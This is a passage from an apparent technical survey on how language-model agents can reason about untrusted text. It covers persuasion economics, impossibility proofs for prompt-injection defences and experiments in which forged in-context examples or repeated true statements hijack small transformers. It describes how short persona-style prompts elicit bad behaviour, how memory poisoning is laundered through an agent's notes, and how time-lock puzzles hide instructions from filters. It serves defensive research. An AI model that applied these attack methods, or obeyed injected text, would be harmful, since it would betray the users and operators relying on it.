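| $1,000 | 0.53 | 2.00 |
| No limit | 0.50 | Unlimited |

An absurd price always moves the estimate by the full limit, so a limit of c thousand dollars gives a worst-case squared error of 1 + c². Because c is squared, small limits add very little to the error. A limit of $300 gets the agent about half of the possible benefit and raises the worst-case error by only 9%.

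This is a much better tradeoff than the coin-tossing agent faced with its pull requests, where half-trusting a bad adviser halved its accuracy, because an estimate can move part of the way towards a suggestion but an agent must either merge a pull request or not. The rule isn't exactly optimal in Hodges and Lehmann's sense, but it is close to something a Bayesian would do anyway. Pericchi and Perez show that a double-exponential distribution, with tails heavier than the normal's and lighter than the Cauchy's, leads to essentially the same limited move.

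A language model could supply both numbers, and a line of code could apply the limit, as long as the model produces its own estimate before the adviser's text enters the context.

### Senders who choose their reports

In all these models, the agent fixes its view of the source in advance, but a sender with a goal will choose its reports with the agent's reasoning in mind. Economists have studied what such a sender can achieve against a Bayesian who knows the sender's goal and expects manipulation.

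*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run but must report the full result honestly. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation but still convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent.

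The judge still reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, the same as if there were no investigation and she acquitted everyone. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the information but, by Good's theorem, cannot leave her worse off than she would be without it.

The only limit Bayes' rule places on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs after the report, averaged over all possible reports, must equal her belief before it. A sender can therefore raise a Bayesian's belief from p to t or higher with probability at most p/t, which here is 0.3/0.5 = 60%.

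Designers can use the limit to check an agent. Suppose 5% of refund claims of a certain kind are genuine, and the agent should pay only when a claim is more likely genuine than not. An agent with accurate beliefs will pay at most 10% of these claims in the long run. If it pays 30%, its model of the senders is wrong.

Demanding stronger evidence also changes what the sender provides. If the judge could bind herself to convict only at 95% certainty, the prosecutor would have to run a much more accurate investigation, and the judge would be right about 98% of the time. She has to bind herself because she would be tempted to convict at 60% certainty. Software can hold an agent to such a threshold more easily than a judge can hold herself. A contributor who chooses which tests to run on a pull request, and must publish every result, is in the prosecutor's position.

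Most text on the web is written under no such duty to report honestly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows the truth and can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. It shows that in equilibrium, when each side responds as well as it can to the other, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth.

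Suppose the fair price of a repair is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and a contractor always wants the customer's estimate to be $1,000 too high. The customer couldn't trust an exact figure, because the contractor would inflate it. The contractor can still credibly say whether the price is below or above $13,000, and the customer then estimates $11,500 or $16,500. If the fair price is exactly $13,000, the contractor would like the customer to believe $14,000, which is equally far from both estimates, so the contractor gains nothing by lying. The customer's typical error falls from about $2,900 to about $1,800. If the contractor's bias were $100 instead of $1,000, the contractor could credibly say which of seven intervals contains the price, but if it were more than $2,500, the customer should ignore everything the contractor says.

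*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) connects the two settings by letting the sender tamper with an official report with a known probability, much like the ε of the corrupt source. In its example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a vague report, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the leader can tamper with the report one time in three, the firm will no longer make a large investment on the basis of a vague report. The leader therefore commissions a fully revealing one, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If tampering is more likely than that, the firm will not make a large investment even after a fully revealing report. The leader then does best by communicating nothing, and the firm's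 expected profit returns to 1/4.

All these results assume that the receiver understands the speaker's strategy, an assumption Little (2023) points out in a review of formal models of persuasion. Without that knowledge the protection disappears. If the judge mistakes the prosecutor for a neutral investigator whose findings are always right, a prosecutor who is free to lie can declare everyone guilty. The judge will then convict everyone and be right only 30% of the time.

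A long record of messages may not correct such a mistake. In *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023), readers know neither the truth nor whether the sender is honest or hostile. A hostile sender writes what an honest one would write if the facts were different. Suppose 95% of a long series of messages say "yes". They could come from an honest sender who is right 95% of the time about a true claim, or from a hostile one who reverses equally accurate observations of a false claim. The messages are equally likely under both explanations, so more of them cannot show which is correct. Suppose two readers start at even odds on the claim, but one trusts the sender with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.4. Their beliefs in the claim will settle at 90% and 40% and stay there.

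Cheng and Hsiaw find that letting receivers check messages does not limit this kind of deception, but that a sender's concern for its reputation can. However, *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes how a sender can earn trust with accurate and valuable information and later exploit that trust, like the adviser who was honest about 9,999 ordinary tasks and lied about the large payment.

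## Impossibility proofs about language models that read untrusted text

The limits described so far come from work on algorithms, estimators and ideal reasoners, but several researchers have tried to prove limits for language models directly. Most of their proofs are short and rely heavily on their assumptions, so their relevance to a given system depends mainly on whether it satisfies those assumptions.

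### A 2023 bound on long prompts

An early result of this kind treats the prompt as evidence in a Bayesian update. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

**P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.**

Safety training can make the weight α tiny, but they assume that it stays above zero. An attacker then writes a prompt in the style of the ill-behaved component. Each sentence raises the log of the odds on that component by at least β on average, where β measures how differently the two components write. The model's behaviour has a score from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), and the ill-behaved component never averages above some negative level γ. To bring the whole model's average below γ + ε, the attacker needs a prompt of at most about

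**(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)** sentences.

For the Llama family of models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If ln(1/α) is 20 and β is 10, the ill-behaved component has a weight of about two in a billion, yet an attack of 2.6 sentences is enough for ε = 0.01. Making α a million times smaller adds only 1.4 sentences to the attack. Sampling 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds about half a sentence. A protective prompt at the start helps more, because the attack has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length.

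In a test on Llama 2 13B chat, the estimates implied that about three sentences would be enough to make the model behave badly, and its behaviour did change at roughly that length. The researchers took the sentences from a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly, because there is no natural way to extract a real ill-behaved component.

One can split any distribution into two parts, so assuming a mixture is harmless, but assuming that one part stays bad after every possible prompt is strong. The mixture is also easier to mislead than the careful Bayesian agent of the previous section, who never let a single source multiply the odds by more than a fixed cap. The mixture has no such cap because its updates treat every sentence as a genuine sample, even if an adversary chose it.

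Wolf and colleagues concluded that developers need methods that act on the model while it runs. One such method, steering, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) proves that steering can guarantee alignment under the conditions of its framework. The gain in alignment is proportional to the vector's length, while the loss of helpfulness grows with the square of that length, so a vector a tenth as long gives a tenth of the gain and a hundredth of the loss. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a limit on what any training algorithm can achieve with a given base model and reward.

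### Two states that look the same

The 2023 bound concerns users who draw bad behaviour out of a model, whereas Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider an agent that reads other people's text and must decide whether to act on it. They divide what the agent observes into verified evidence and unverified information. Suppose an action is appropriate in one state of the world but inappropriate in a second, where an attacker has produced the same unverified information without contradicting the verified evidence. The agent observes the same thing in both states, so it is equally likely to act in either. Its chance of carrying out the attack in the second state and its chance of blocking the appropriate action in the first therefore add up to 1. This is the two-world inequality with TV = 0.

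Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add what they present as an informal argument about where such pairs of states come from. They borrow it from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may flow. An attacker can lie about any of these. For example, an email might urge the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. Confirming serves the user if this is true, but the same email is an attack if the sender made it up.

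Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem does not show that such a pair exists in any particular deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which norm applies. If a trusted verifier correctly reports whether the action is appropriate, the two observations differ and the theorem no longer applies to them. A corollary shows that if every available set of checks leaves at least one such pair for some action, the limit holds whichever set is chosen. Someone still has to show that a given deployment meets that condition.

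Even when pairs exist, the tradeoff may be small. Suppose an attacker can copy 2% of genuine requests exactly, while the other 98% come with evidence that nobody can forge. A sensible attacker will send only copies, so the agent is in the theorem's situation on every attack. But the agent can stop every attack by refusing all the ambiguous requests, and it then loses 2% of the genuine ones. TV is 0.98, and the two errors add up to 0.02. The loss is more serious if those 2% are the urgent payments.

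### Telling instructions from data inside the model

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make a stronger claim, that the architecture of current models rules out perfect protection. A transformer, the standard architecture, turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector and passes instructions and data through the same layers. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of these internal vectors and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

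**(1 − TV)/2,**

where TV compares the vectors from trusted text with those from untrusted text. This is the two-world inequality again, with the two errors averaged instead of added.

The error is above zero for the vector of an isolated token. The word "the" has the same vector in a system prompt as in an email, and Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in ordinary user messages. This overlap matters little because, after the first layers, a vector also reflects the token's position and the text before it. The proof assumes that the trusted and untrusted distributions overlap for these later vectors too.

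The evidence for that assumption is weak. Pant and colleagues measured the maximum mean discrepancy between 300 system prompts and 300 user messages in Llama 3.1 8B. It was 0.61 at the first layer they measured, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last layer. They interpret these values as substantial overlap, but the statistic cannot establish overlap, because two sets of vectors that lie close together without coinciding have a small discrepancy and a total variation distance of 1. With the kind of kernel they used, a discrepancy of 0.91 implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.64 and sets no upper limit. System prompts and user messages also differ in subject and style, so the figures don't isolate the effect of where the text came from.

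The main theorem concerns what Pant and colleagues call *semantic-faithful control*. A model has this property if two untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead it to make the same decisions about refusing, using tools, routing requests and writing to memory. For instance, a model that refuses a harmful request in plain English should also refuse it in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. A request can be encoded in endlessly many ways and training can cover only some of them, so good behaviour on those doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

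That much is right, but it does not follow, as the proof concludes, that the property fails on some encoding outside the training set. A program that has learned addition from a finite set of sums may still get every sum right, and a model that refuses everything satisfies the property completely. The argument supports the statement in the paper's abstract that perfect prevention "cannot be guaranteed" within the shared layers, but not the claim that perfect prevention is impossible.

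Semantic-faithful control would not solve the agent's problem anyway. An email that falsely reports the department head's approval differs in meaning from one that doesn't mention approval. A model could therefore pay the refund because of the false report and still satisfy semantic-faithful control.

Pant and colleagues exempt several architectures from their theorem:

- models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, which interact only through a restricted interface;
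- models in which hard masks keep untrusted text out of the computations that control decisions;
- systems in which software outside the model decides on tool use, routing and memory writes;
- models that attach a tag to each vector that users cannot write and later layers cannot change.

They cite ASIDE, a design that transforms the vectors of data tokens from the first layer on, as an early case of tagging. Pant and colleagues point out that a token's position in the prompt shows the model where text came from but doesn't force it to act accordingly, and the same seems true of tags.

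Software outside the model gives a firmer guarantee. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, ranks each input by the channel it arrives through. Ordinary code then uses only trusted inputs to choose the operation and authorise actions. Because the number of ranks is finite, Shkolnikov could prove by checking every case that untrusted text cannot change the operation or trigger an action. The proof doesn't cover the wording of the answer, which untrusted text can still influence. Shkolnikov could only measure how often the wording resisted attack. That rate rose from 27% to 94% with a Gemma 4 model, and was 87% against attackers who adapted to the defence.

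### A wrapper that rewrites prompts

Many defences leave the model alone and process its input instead. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper D that rewrites each prompt x before the model sees it. A score f(x) measures how far the model's response departs from what it should be, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. They prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

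1. It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
2. It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
3. It makes every output safe, so the score after rewriting is always below τ.

The theorem assumes that f is also continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it is all in one piece.

To see why, suppose each prompt is a point on a line from 0 to 1, its score is its position, and the threshold τ is 0.5. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not below the threshold. The general proof works the same way. The set of prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged includes its own limit points, and in a connected space the safe prompts have a limit point on the boundary. Bhatt and colleagues checked the argument in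 Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

So far the wrapper has failed on a single prompt, exactly at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues point out that this failure is harmless if the model responds to that prompt with a polite refusal. They also prove a stronger theorem, that a whole region stays unsafe if the score rises steeply enough past the boundary relative to how much the wrapper can lower it.

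To test this, they scored 82 kinds of prompt on a two-dimensional grid for GPT-3.5 Turbo and simulated several wrappers. With a smooth wrapper, the theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and all three did. They also simulated wrappers that could make abrupt jumps, and one that could move a prompt up to eight grid steps left no unsafe cells. This suggests that the impossibility result depends heavily on the wrapper being continuous.

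### Continuity and connectedness for text

Prompts are strings of tokens, and there is no string halfway between two strings that differ by one token. Mathematicians usually treat such a set as a space that is not connected and on which every function is continuous, so the theorem doesn't apply. In the simplest counterexample, which Bhatt and colleagues give themselves, there are only two prompts, one safe and one unsafe, and a wrapper that turns both into the safe one has all three properties.

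They reply that one can always draw a continuous score through a finite set of observed prompts, and that the theorem then holds for that score. However, the prompt on which the wrapper fails may not exist. Suppose the only real prompts on the line are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A wrapper can leave the first two alone and move the others to 0.4, which makes every real prompt safe. One can extend this wrapper continuously to the whole line so that it fails only at 0.5, where there is no real prompt.

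Another way to fill the gaps is to use the vectors inside a model. The vectors of real tokens form a finite set, but Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* that models also respond meaningfully to points in between. An unsafe point between two tokens is a problem if the attacker can feed vectors straight into the model, but an attacker who can only put text on a web page cannot reach it.

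A third approach measures distance by the share of tokens that differ. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove that many transformers are continuous in this sense. For any ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that if two prompts have the same length and the same last token, and differ in at most a share δ of their tokens, their next-token probabilities are within ε of each other. The theorem covers models whose position information stays within fixed bounds, which Pasten and colleagues believe includes most modern models.

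Under this theorem, replacing a small enough part of a long prompt barely changes the next-token probabilities, whether an attacker inserts a lie or an honest adviser inserts a useful correction. The theorem doesn't specify how small the part has to be, and it doesn't restore the trilemma. For example, in a row of ten prompts where each differs from the next by one token and only the first four are safe, a wrapper can replace prompts five to ten with prompt four. This wrapper never moves neighbours further apart, leaves the safe prompts unchanged and makes every resulting prompt safe.

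Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which avoids these difficulties. It shows that a wrapper that preserves safe prompts and makes every output safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This result has little force, because filters are supposed to do that. In practice, it means that any software that logs attacks has to run before the wrapper.

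### Wrappers that may refuse

A wrapper that can refuse prompts escapes the trilemma, even in a connected space. On the line, it can leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and replace all the others with a fixed harmless one. This wrapper is discontinuous at 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude blocklists, classifiers and other systems that reject or redirect prompts. Many deployed filters work this way, so the theorem leaves out much of what developers use.

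Refusal can also block legitimate work. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, most intervene so coarsely that they lose the harmless parts of a task along with the attack. If a filter finds one injected line in a twenty-page report and discards the report, the user loses all the useful material in it. The wrapper also has to recognise which prompts are unsafe, and the two-world inequality applies in full to that decision.

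A filter with limited computing time can fail to tell prompts apart even when they differ. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles, which a sender can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long computation. The paper constructs a language model that solves such puzzles and follows the instructions hidden inside. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish prompts that hide instructions this way from innocent ones. TV overstates what such a filter can do, because it measures how well an observer with unlimited computing time could tell the prompts apart.

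The result doesn't cover filters as powerful as the model, or defences with access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues also prove only that *some* models are impossible to filter, and they concede that the models in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before. Their example is a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed purely theoretical until an attacker used it to steal over $60 million in 2016.

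### Worst cases, base rates and design

A sceptical engineer could object that these theorems don't help anyone build anything. No security measure is perfect, so nobody expected the perfection they rule out. They also concern worst-case error, while a business cares about expected loss, which depends on how common attacks are and how much each mistake costs.

The objection has some merit. Suppose an agent handles refund claims, and forged claims look identical to genuine ones. Paying a forged claim costs $1,000, and refusing a genuine one costs $20 in complaints and staff time. A $5 phone call to the department head always establishes whether a claim is genuine. In a month with 999 genuine claims, the total losses are as follows.

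| Forged claims | Pay every claim | Refuse every claim | Telephone about every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $19,980 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $19,980 | $5,045 |
| 100 | $100,000 | $19,980 | $5,495 |

With one forgery a month, paying every claim is clearly the best policy, even though every forgery succeeds and the worst-case error is therefore as high as possible. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem holds here, but it is not a reason to change the policy.

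But the number of forgeries depends on the agent's policy. Once attackers learn that the agent pays every claim, they will send more, and a language model can write them for almost nothing. At six or more forgeries a month, telephoning is the cheapest option. If the agent then telephones about every claim, forging no longer makes money and the attackers may give up, which would make the calls look like a waste of $5,000 a month. A base rate measured under one policy is therefore a poor guide to the rate under another, and worst-case theorems are useful because they don't depend on it.

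The theorems are also more useful when they identify what a defense is missing. *SMSR* (2026) proves that no deterministic filter that judges an agent's stored memories by content alone can give a worst-case guarantee. An attacker can add one false claim to a long, on-topic entry, which hardly changes the measurements the filter relies on. A designer can respond by recording where each memory came from or by using a randomized method, which the theorem doesn't cover.

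Records of origin can fail too. If an agent summarises a hostile page in its own notes, it may later treat those notes as its own trusted work. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports a machine-checked proof that no defence based on content or on a text's history of derivation withstands this laundering. The system has to attach the origin permanently when it first writes the text. In tests reported in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), laundering succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that scored content and 47% of the time against one that tracked derivation. It never succeeded against a defence with permanent origins, which still allowed every legitimate action.

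Other proofs establish what a design can guarantee. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) covers agents that permanently lose access to every tool an injection could call as soon as they read untrusted text. A machine-checked proof shows that this is enough to protect against injections that each make one call on a schedule fixed in advance, however the model behaves within those limits. The guarantee excludes, among other cases, a model that decides when to obey based on a secret.

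This protection requires the agent to give up those tools even when the text it has read is honest. It is also incomplete. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) points out that blocking injected calls doesn't stop an attacker's answer from reaching a call that was already planned. If the plan is to read a supplier's page and then email the price to the user, the block prevents any extra email, but a false price still goes out in the planned one.

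## Experiments with small transformers trained on known tasks

The proofs so far establish limits on what any system can do with untrusted text, but they don't show how a trained model uses its context. It is hard to judge how well a large language model does this, because nobody can compute the best possible answer to an open-ended prompt. Researchers therefore train small transformers on artificial tasks where they know exactly how the honest examples are generated. They can then compute the best possible prediction from any prompt and compare the model's prediction with it.

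The standard task is in-context linear regression. Each prompt contains worked examples generated from a hidden list of weights. Each example pairs a list of random numbers, the features, with a label, which is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The prompt ends with a new list of features, the query, and the model has to predict its label. The weights change with every prompt, so the model can't memorise them.

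Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, used 20 weights and 40 examples, with no noise in the labels. A model that ignores the examples does best by always answering zero, which gives a baseline expected squared error of 20. Twenty honest examples determine the weights exactly, so the lowest possible error on an honest prompt is 0.

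An algorithm that reads these prompts could also be fully robust to a minority of forgeries. Suppose a forger replaces 7 of the 40 examples. The true weights still fit the other 33 perfectly, while any other weights fit at most 26, counting 19 honest examples and all 7 forged ones. Searching for the weights that fit the most examples will therefore find the true ones, and the same argument works for up to 10 forgeries. The search would be slow, but it shows that the task does not make a tradeoff unavoidable at this level of corruption, so if a transformer does worse, the cause is the model or its training.

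### One gradient step

The simplest transformer for this task has one layer and uses linear attention, a version of attention without the usual normalisation of its weights. Earlier theoretical work showed that, after training, its prediction is

**(1/M) Σ y_i (x_i · W x_query),**

where M is the number of examples, x_i and y_i are the features and label of example i, and W is a matrix fixed in training. One step of gradient descent gives the same formula. Start with all weights at zero and move them in the direction that reduces the squared error on the examples fastest. That direction is the sum of the y_i x_i, so the new weights are a multiple of their average. With 40 examples and 20 weights, the best version of this rule has an expected squared error of about 6.9.

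Anwar and colleagues proved that a single forged example can make this model output any number. Suppose there is only one weight, the rule is y = 3x, and x is 1 or −1 in all 40 examples. The product of x and y is then 3 in every example, so the average product is 3, and the model correctly predicts 6 for a query of x = 2. A forger who wants it to predict 100 replaces one example with x = 1 and y = 1,883. The average becomes 50 and the prediction 100. If the number of examples doubles, the forger only needs a number about twice as large.

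The model fails because one forged label can shift its prediction by any amount, just as one entry can shift a mean. Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a linear rule, has the same weakness. In the full task, an attacker who changes one label typically has to set it to about 100 to shift the prediction by 5, while genuine labels rarely exceed 10. The forged label would be easy to spot, but a single gradient step cannot discard it.

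### What adversarial training gains and costs

Anwar and colleagues then tested transformers built like OpenAI's GPT-2, but with 8 layers and only 6.4 million parameters. They picked a few examples at random and adjusted them over 100 steps to push the prediction towards a chosen wrong answer, which requires full access to the model. Changing the features of one example brought the prediction very close to that answer, while attacks on labels generally needed several examples.

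Forgeries computed for the one-layer model raised the larger models' error but didn't produce the attacker's target answer, so the larger models probably don't use a single gradient step. Attacks designed for one larger model also often missed the target on another that differed only in its random initialization. An attacker without access to the model would therefore find it harder to cause a specific wrong answer, but not necessarily harder to cause an error.

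Adversarial training means attacking the model during training and teaching it to answer correctly anyway. The researchers did this either for 500,000 steps from the start or for 100,000 steps after ordinary training, and the shorter adversarial training worked about as well. Models trained against three forged examples could also resist seven, more than a sixth of the prompt, especially when the training attacks changed features. Training against forged features also helped a lot against attacks that changed both features and labels, but only modestly against attacks that changed labels alone.

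Training against forged labels made the models moderately worse on honest prompts, and the other kinds of training made them only very slightly worse. This tradeoff is much better than the one in ski rental, though the robustness is only against the attack the researchers ran.

Longer prompts helped when the number of forgeries was fixed, but not when forgeries made up a fixed share of the prompt. This agrees with the statistical results, in which the contamination fraction ε determines the unavoidable error.

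Other tasks do force a tradeoff. Suppose a model has to sort queries into two classes by two features. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.3 and −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The most accurate linear rule relies mainly on the second feature and misclassifies 0.08% of honest queries. But an attacker who can shift a query by 0.3 in any direction can cancel that feature's signal, which raises the error to 38%. The most robust rule gives the first feature more weight than the most accurate rule does. This lowers the error under attack to 18% but raises the error on honest queries to 4.6%.

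In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proved that a deep enough linear transformer trained against adversarial shifts to the query can learn the most robust rule for a new task from honest examples in its prompt. A transformer with standard training can't, even with unlimited data. The theorem doesn't cover forged examples, because its attacker alters only the query.

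### True examples that mislead

An attacker can sometimes change a model's answer using only true statements, which is called *context hijacking*. GPT-2 completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put copies of the true sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" in front of that prompt. The 12-layer version of GPT-2 switched to "basketball" after 2 copies, the 24-layer version after 8 and the 36-layer version after 11.

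The deeper versions of GPT-2 are also wider, so this test can't isolate the effect of depth. Li and colleagues therefore analysed linear transformers on a classification task in which the label is 1 or −1, depending on which side of a hidden boundary the features lie. The boundary varies from prompt to prompt around a common average. A model can memorise the average in training, so it can give a reasonable answer before it reads any examples.

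To build a misleading example, they move the query to the boundary and give it the label of the other side. This is the limit of a correctly labelled example just across the boundary. The prompt then consists of N copies of it. An L-layer model can carry out L gradient steps, starting from the memorised average, and Li and colleagues prove that the error of the best such procedure is at most

**c₁ − c₂(1 − a/L)^L.**

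Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Apart from logarithmic factors, a is proportional to Nd/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of examples in each training prompt. The bound therefore rises with the number of copies and falls with the length of the training prompts.

Depth lowers the bound because many small steps overshoot less than one large step. At a = 0.8, the factor (1 − a/L)^L is 0.2 for one layer, 0.36 for two and 0.43 for eight, and it never exceeds 0.45 at any depth. Most of the guaranteed gain therefore comes from the first few layers.

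Accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, as the copies accumulated. It fell more slowly in deeper models and in models trained on longer prompts.

This failure is avoidable in principle. Because the labels follow the boundary exactly, a second copy of an example adds no information, and an ideal reader would give the same answer after a hundred copies as after one. The transformers instead treat each copy as new evidence, like an agent that counts eleven web pages that share one source as eleven sources.

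Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from depth. One likely reason is that their attacker tailors the forgeries to each model, while Li and colleagues give every model the same kind of misleading example. Another is that the model has no memorised answer to fall back on in the regression task. Depth may therefore help against fixed bad advice but not against an adversary who adapts to the model.

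### How closely models follow Bayes' rule

Many researchers describe in-context learning as approximate Bayesian inference. On this account, training gives the model a prior over tasks, and the examples in the prompt update it. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, make this precise by splitting the expected squared error into two parts:

**error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.**

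The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and that of an ideal Bayesian who knows the distribution the prompts are drawn from. The posterior variance is the ideal Bayesian's own expected squared error. In the regression task with 20 weights, ten honest examples leave ten directions of the weight vector undetermined, so even the ideal Bayesian has an expected squared error of 10. After twenty examples, its error is zero. The one-layer model's error of 6.9 after forty examples is therefore all Bayes gap. More training can shrink the gap if the architecture allows it, but only more examples in the prompt can reduce the posterior variance.

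Wakayama and Suzuki trained a GPT-2-style model on a mixture of linear and nonlinear rules for which they could compute the ideal prediction. With enough training, the model's error closely matched that of the ideal Bayesian predictor. After a few examples, the model's error was almost as low as that of a Bayesian predictor given the type of rule in advance. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) treats pretraining similarly and proves that a transformer can adapt at the best possible rate to tasks of unknown difficulty.

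The prior depends on what the model saw in training. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a limited number of tasks drawn from a wider family. In one setting, the model had to predict the colours of balls drawn from an urn. Models trained on few urns made predictions as if no other urns existed, while models trained on many allowed for any possible mixture of colours. Models trained on an intermediate number first allowed for any mixture, then switched with further training to predicting as if the training urns were the only ones.

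A similar account fits a much larger model. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts containing up to 128 questions with answers in the style of some persona, such as a psychopathic one. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same style. Their formula for the log-odds is

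**b + γN^(1−α),**

where b is the model's initial inclination, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is a discount that makes later examples count for less. Predictions from a version that also covers steering had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. The table shows the formula with the illustrative values b = −5, γ = 1 and α = 0.5.

| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds | Chance of answering in the persona's style |
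|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 4 | −3 | 5% |
| 16 | −1 | 27% |
| 25 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 1 | 73% |
| 64 | 3 | 95% |

Testing this model with four examples would reveal little about how it behaves with 36. A Bayesian who allows for a corrupt source would limit how far one prompt can shift their beliefs. The formula has no such limit, so a long enough prompt can outweigh any prior. However, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula only to average behaviour on concepts with two options, so it may not hold for much longer prompts.

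### Evidence against the Bayesian account

The order of independent examples doesn't affect an exact Bayesian's predictions, but shuffling them often changes a transformer's. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) also cite two 2024 studies in which language models failed another test of exact Bayesian prediction. They accept that these results rule out exact Bayesian inference, and measure how much the departures from it worsen predictions.

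One experiment showed Qwen2.5 models 256 symbols from a random source and compared their predictions for the next symbol with an ideal Bayesian's. With 1% uniform guessing mixed in, the models lost between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction relative to the ideal, where a fair coin flip carries 1 bit. When the models had few symbols to learn from, their predictions were much closer to the Bayesian's than to the raw frequencies. In small transformers trained from scratch, sensitivity to the order of the symbols came from the part of the model that encodes position. Without that part, shuffling the symbols had no measurable effect.

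These results show that models can be nearly Bayesian on average when the source is honest. They don't show robustness, because an attacker can choose prompts that an honest source would almost never produce. Wakayama and Suzuki's theorem on changed inputs doesn't cover forged labels either, since it assumes that the tasks and the noise stay the same.

In the regression experiments, least squares gives the ideal Bayesian's answer with forty honest examples. Earlier studies had argued that GPT-2-style transformers learn to imitate least squares. Anwar and colleagues found that the transformers' answers diverged from those of least squares on forged prompts, and that the difference grew as the attacker's target moved away from the truth.

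Even a transformer that perfectly imitated the ideal Bayesian would not be safe if all its training prompts were honest, because the ideal Bayesian for such prompts gives forgery a probability of zero and takes every example at face value. More training on honest prompts would bring the model closer to doing the same. Large language models' training text does contain errors and lies, so they presumably learn to discount some statements. But published lies may be a poor guide to the ones an attacker would put in a prompt.

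### Training on contaminated contexts

The obvious remedy is to include forged examples in the training prompts. If a known share ε of the examples comes from a known kind of forger, the best predictor for those prompts is a Bayesian one that assumes the same share and kind of forger. The designer's choice of ε again works as a trust parameter.

*Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) trained neural networks to estimate the mean of a normal distribution from data containing outliers. One network, trained on data in which 10% of the values came from the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, learned to treat data much like Tukey's biweight, a statistical method that ignores values far from the rest. Networks trained with milder outliers became more sensitive again to extreme ones, probably because they had never seen any in training.

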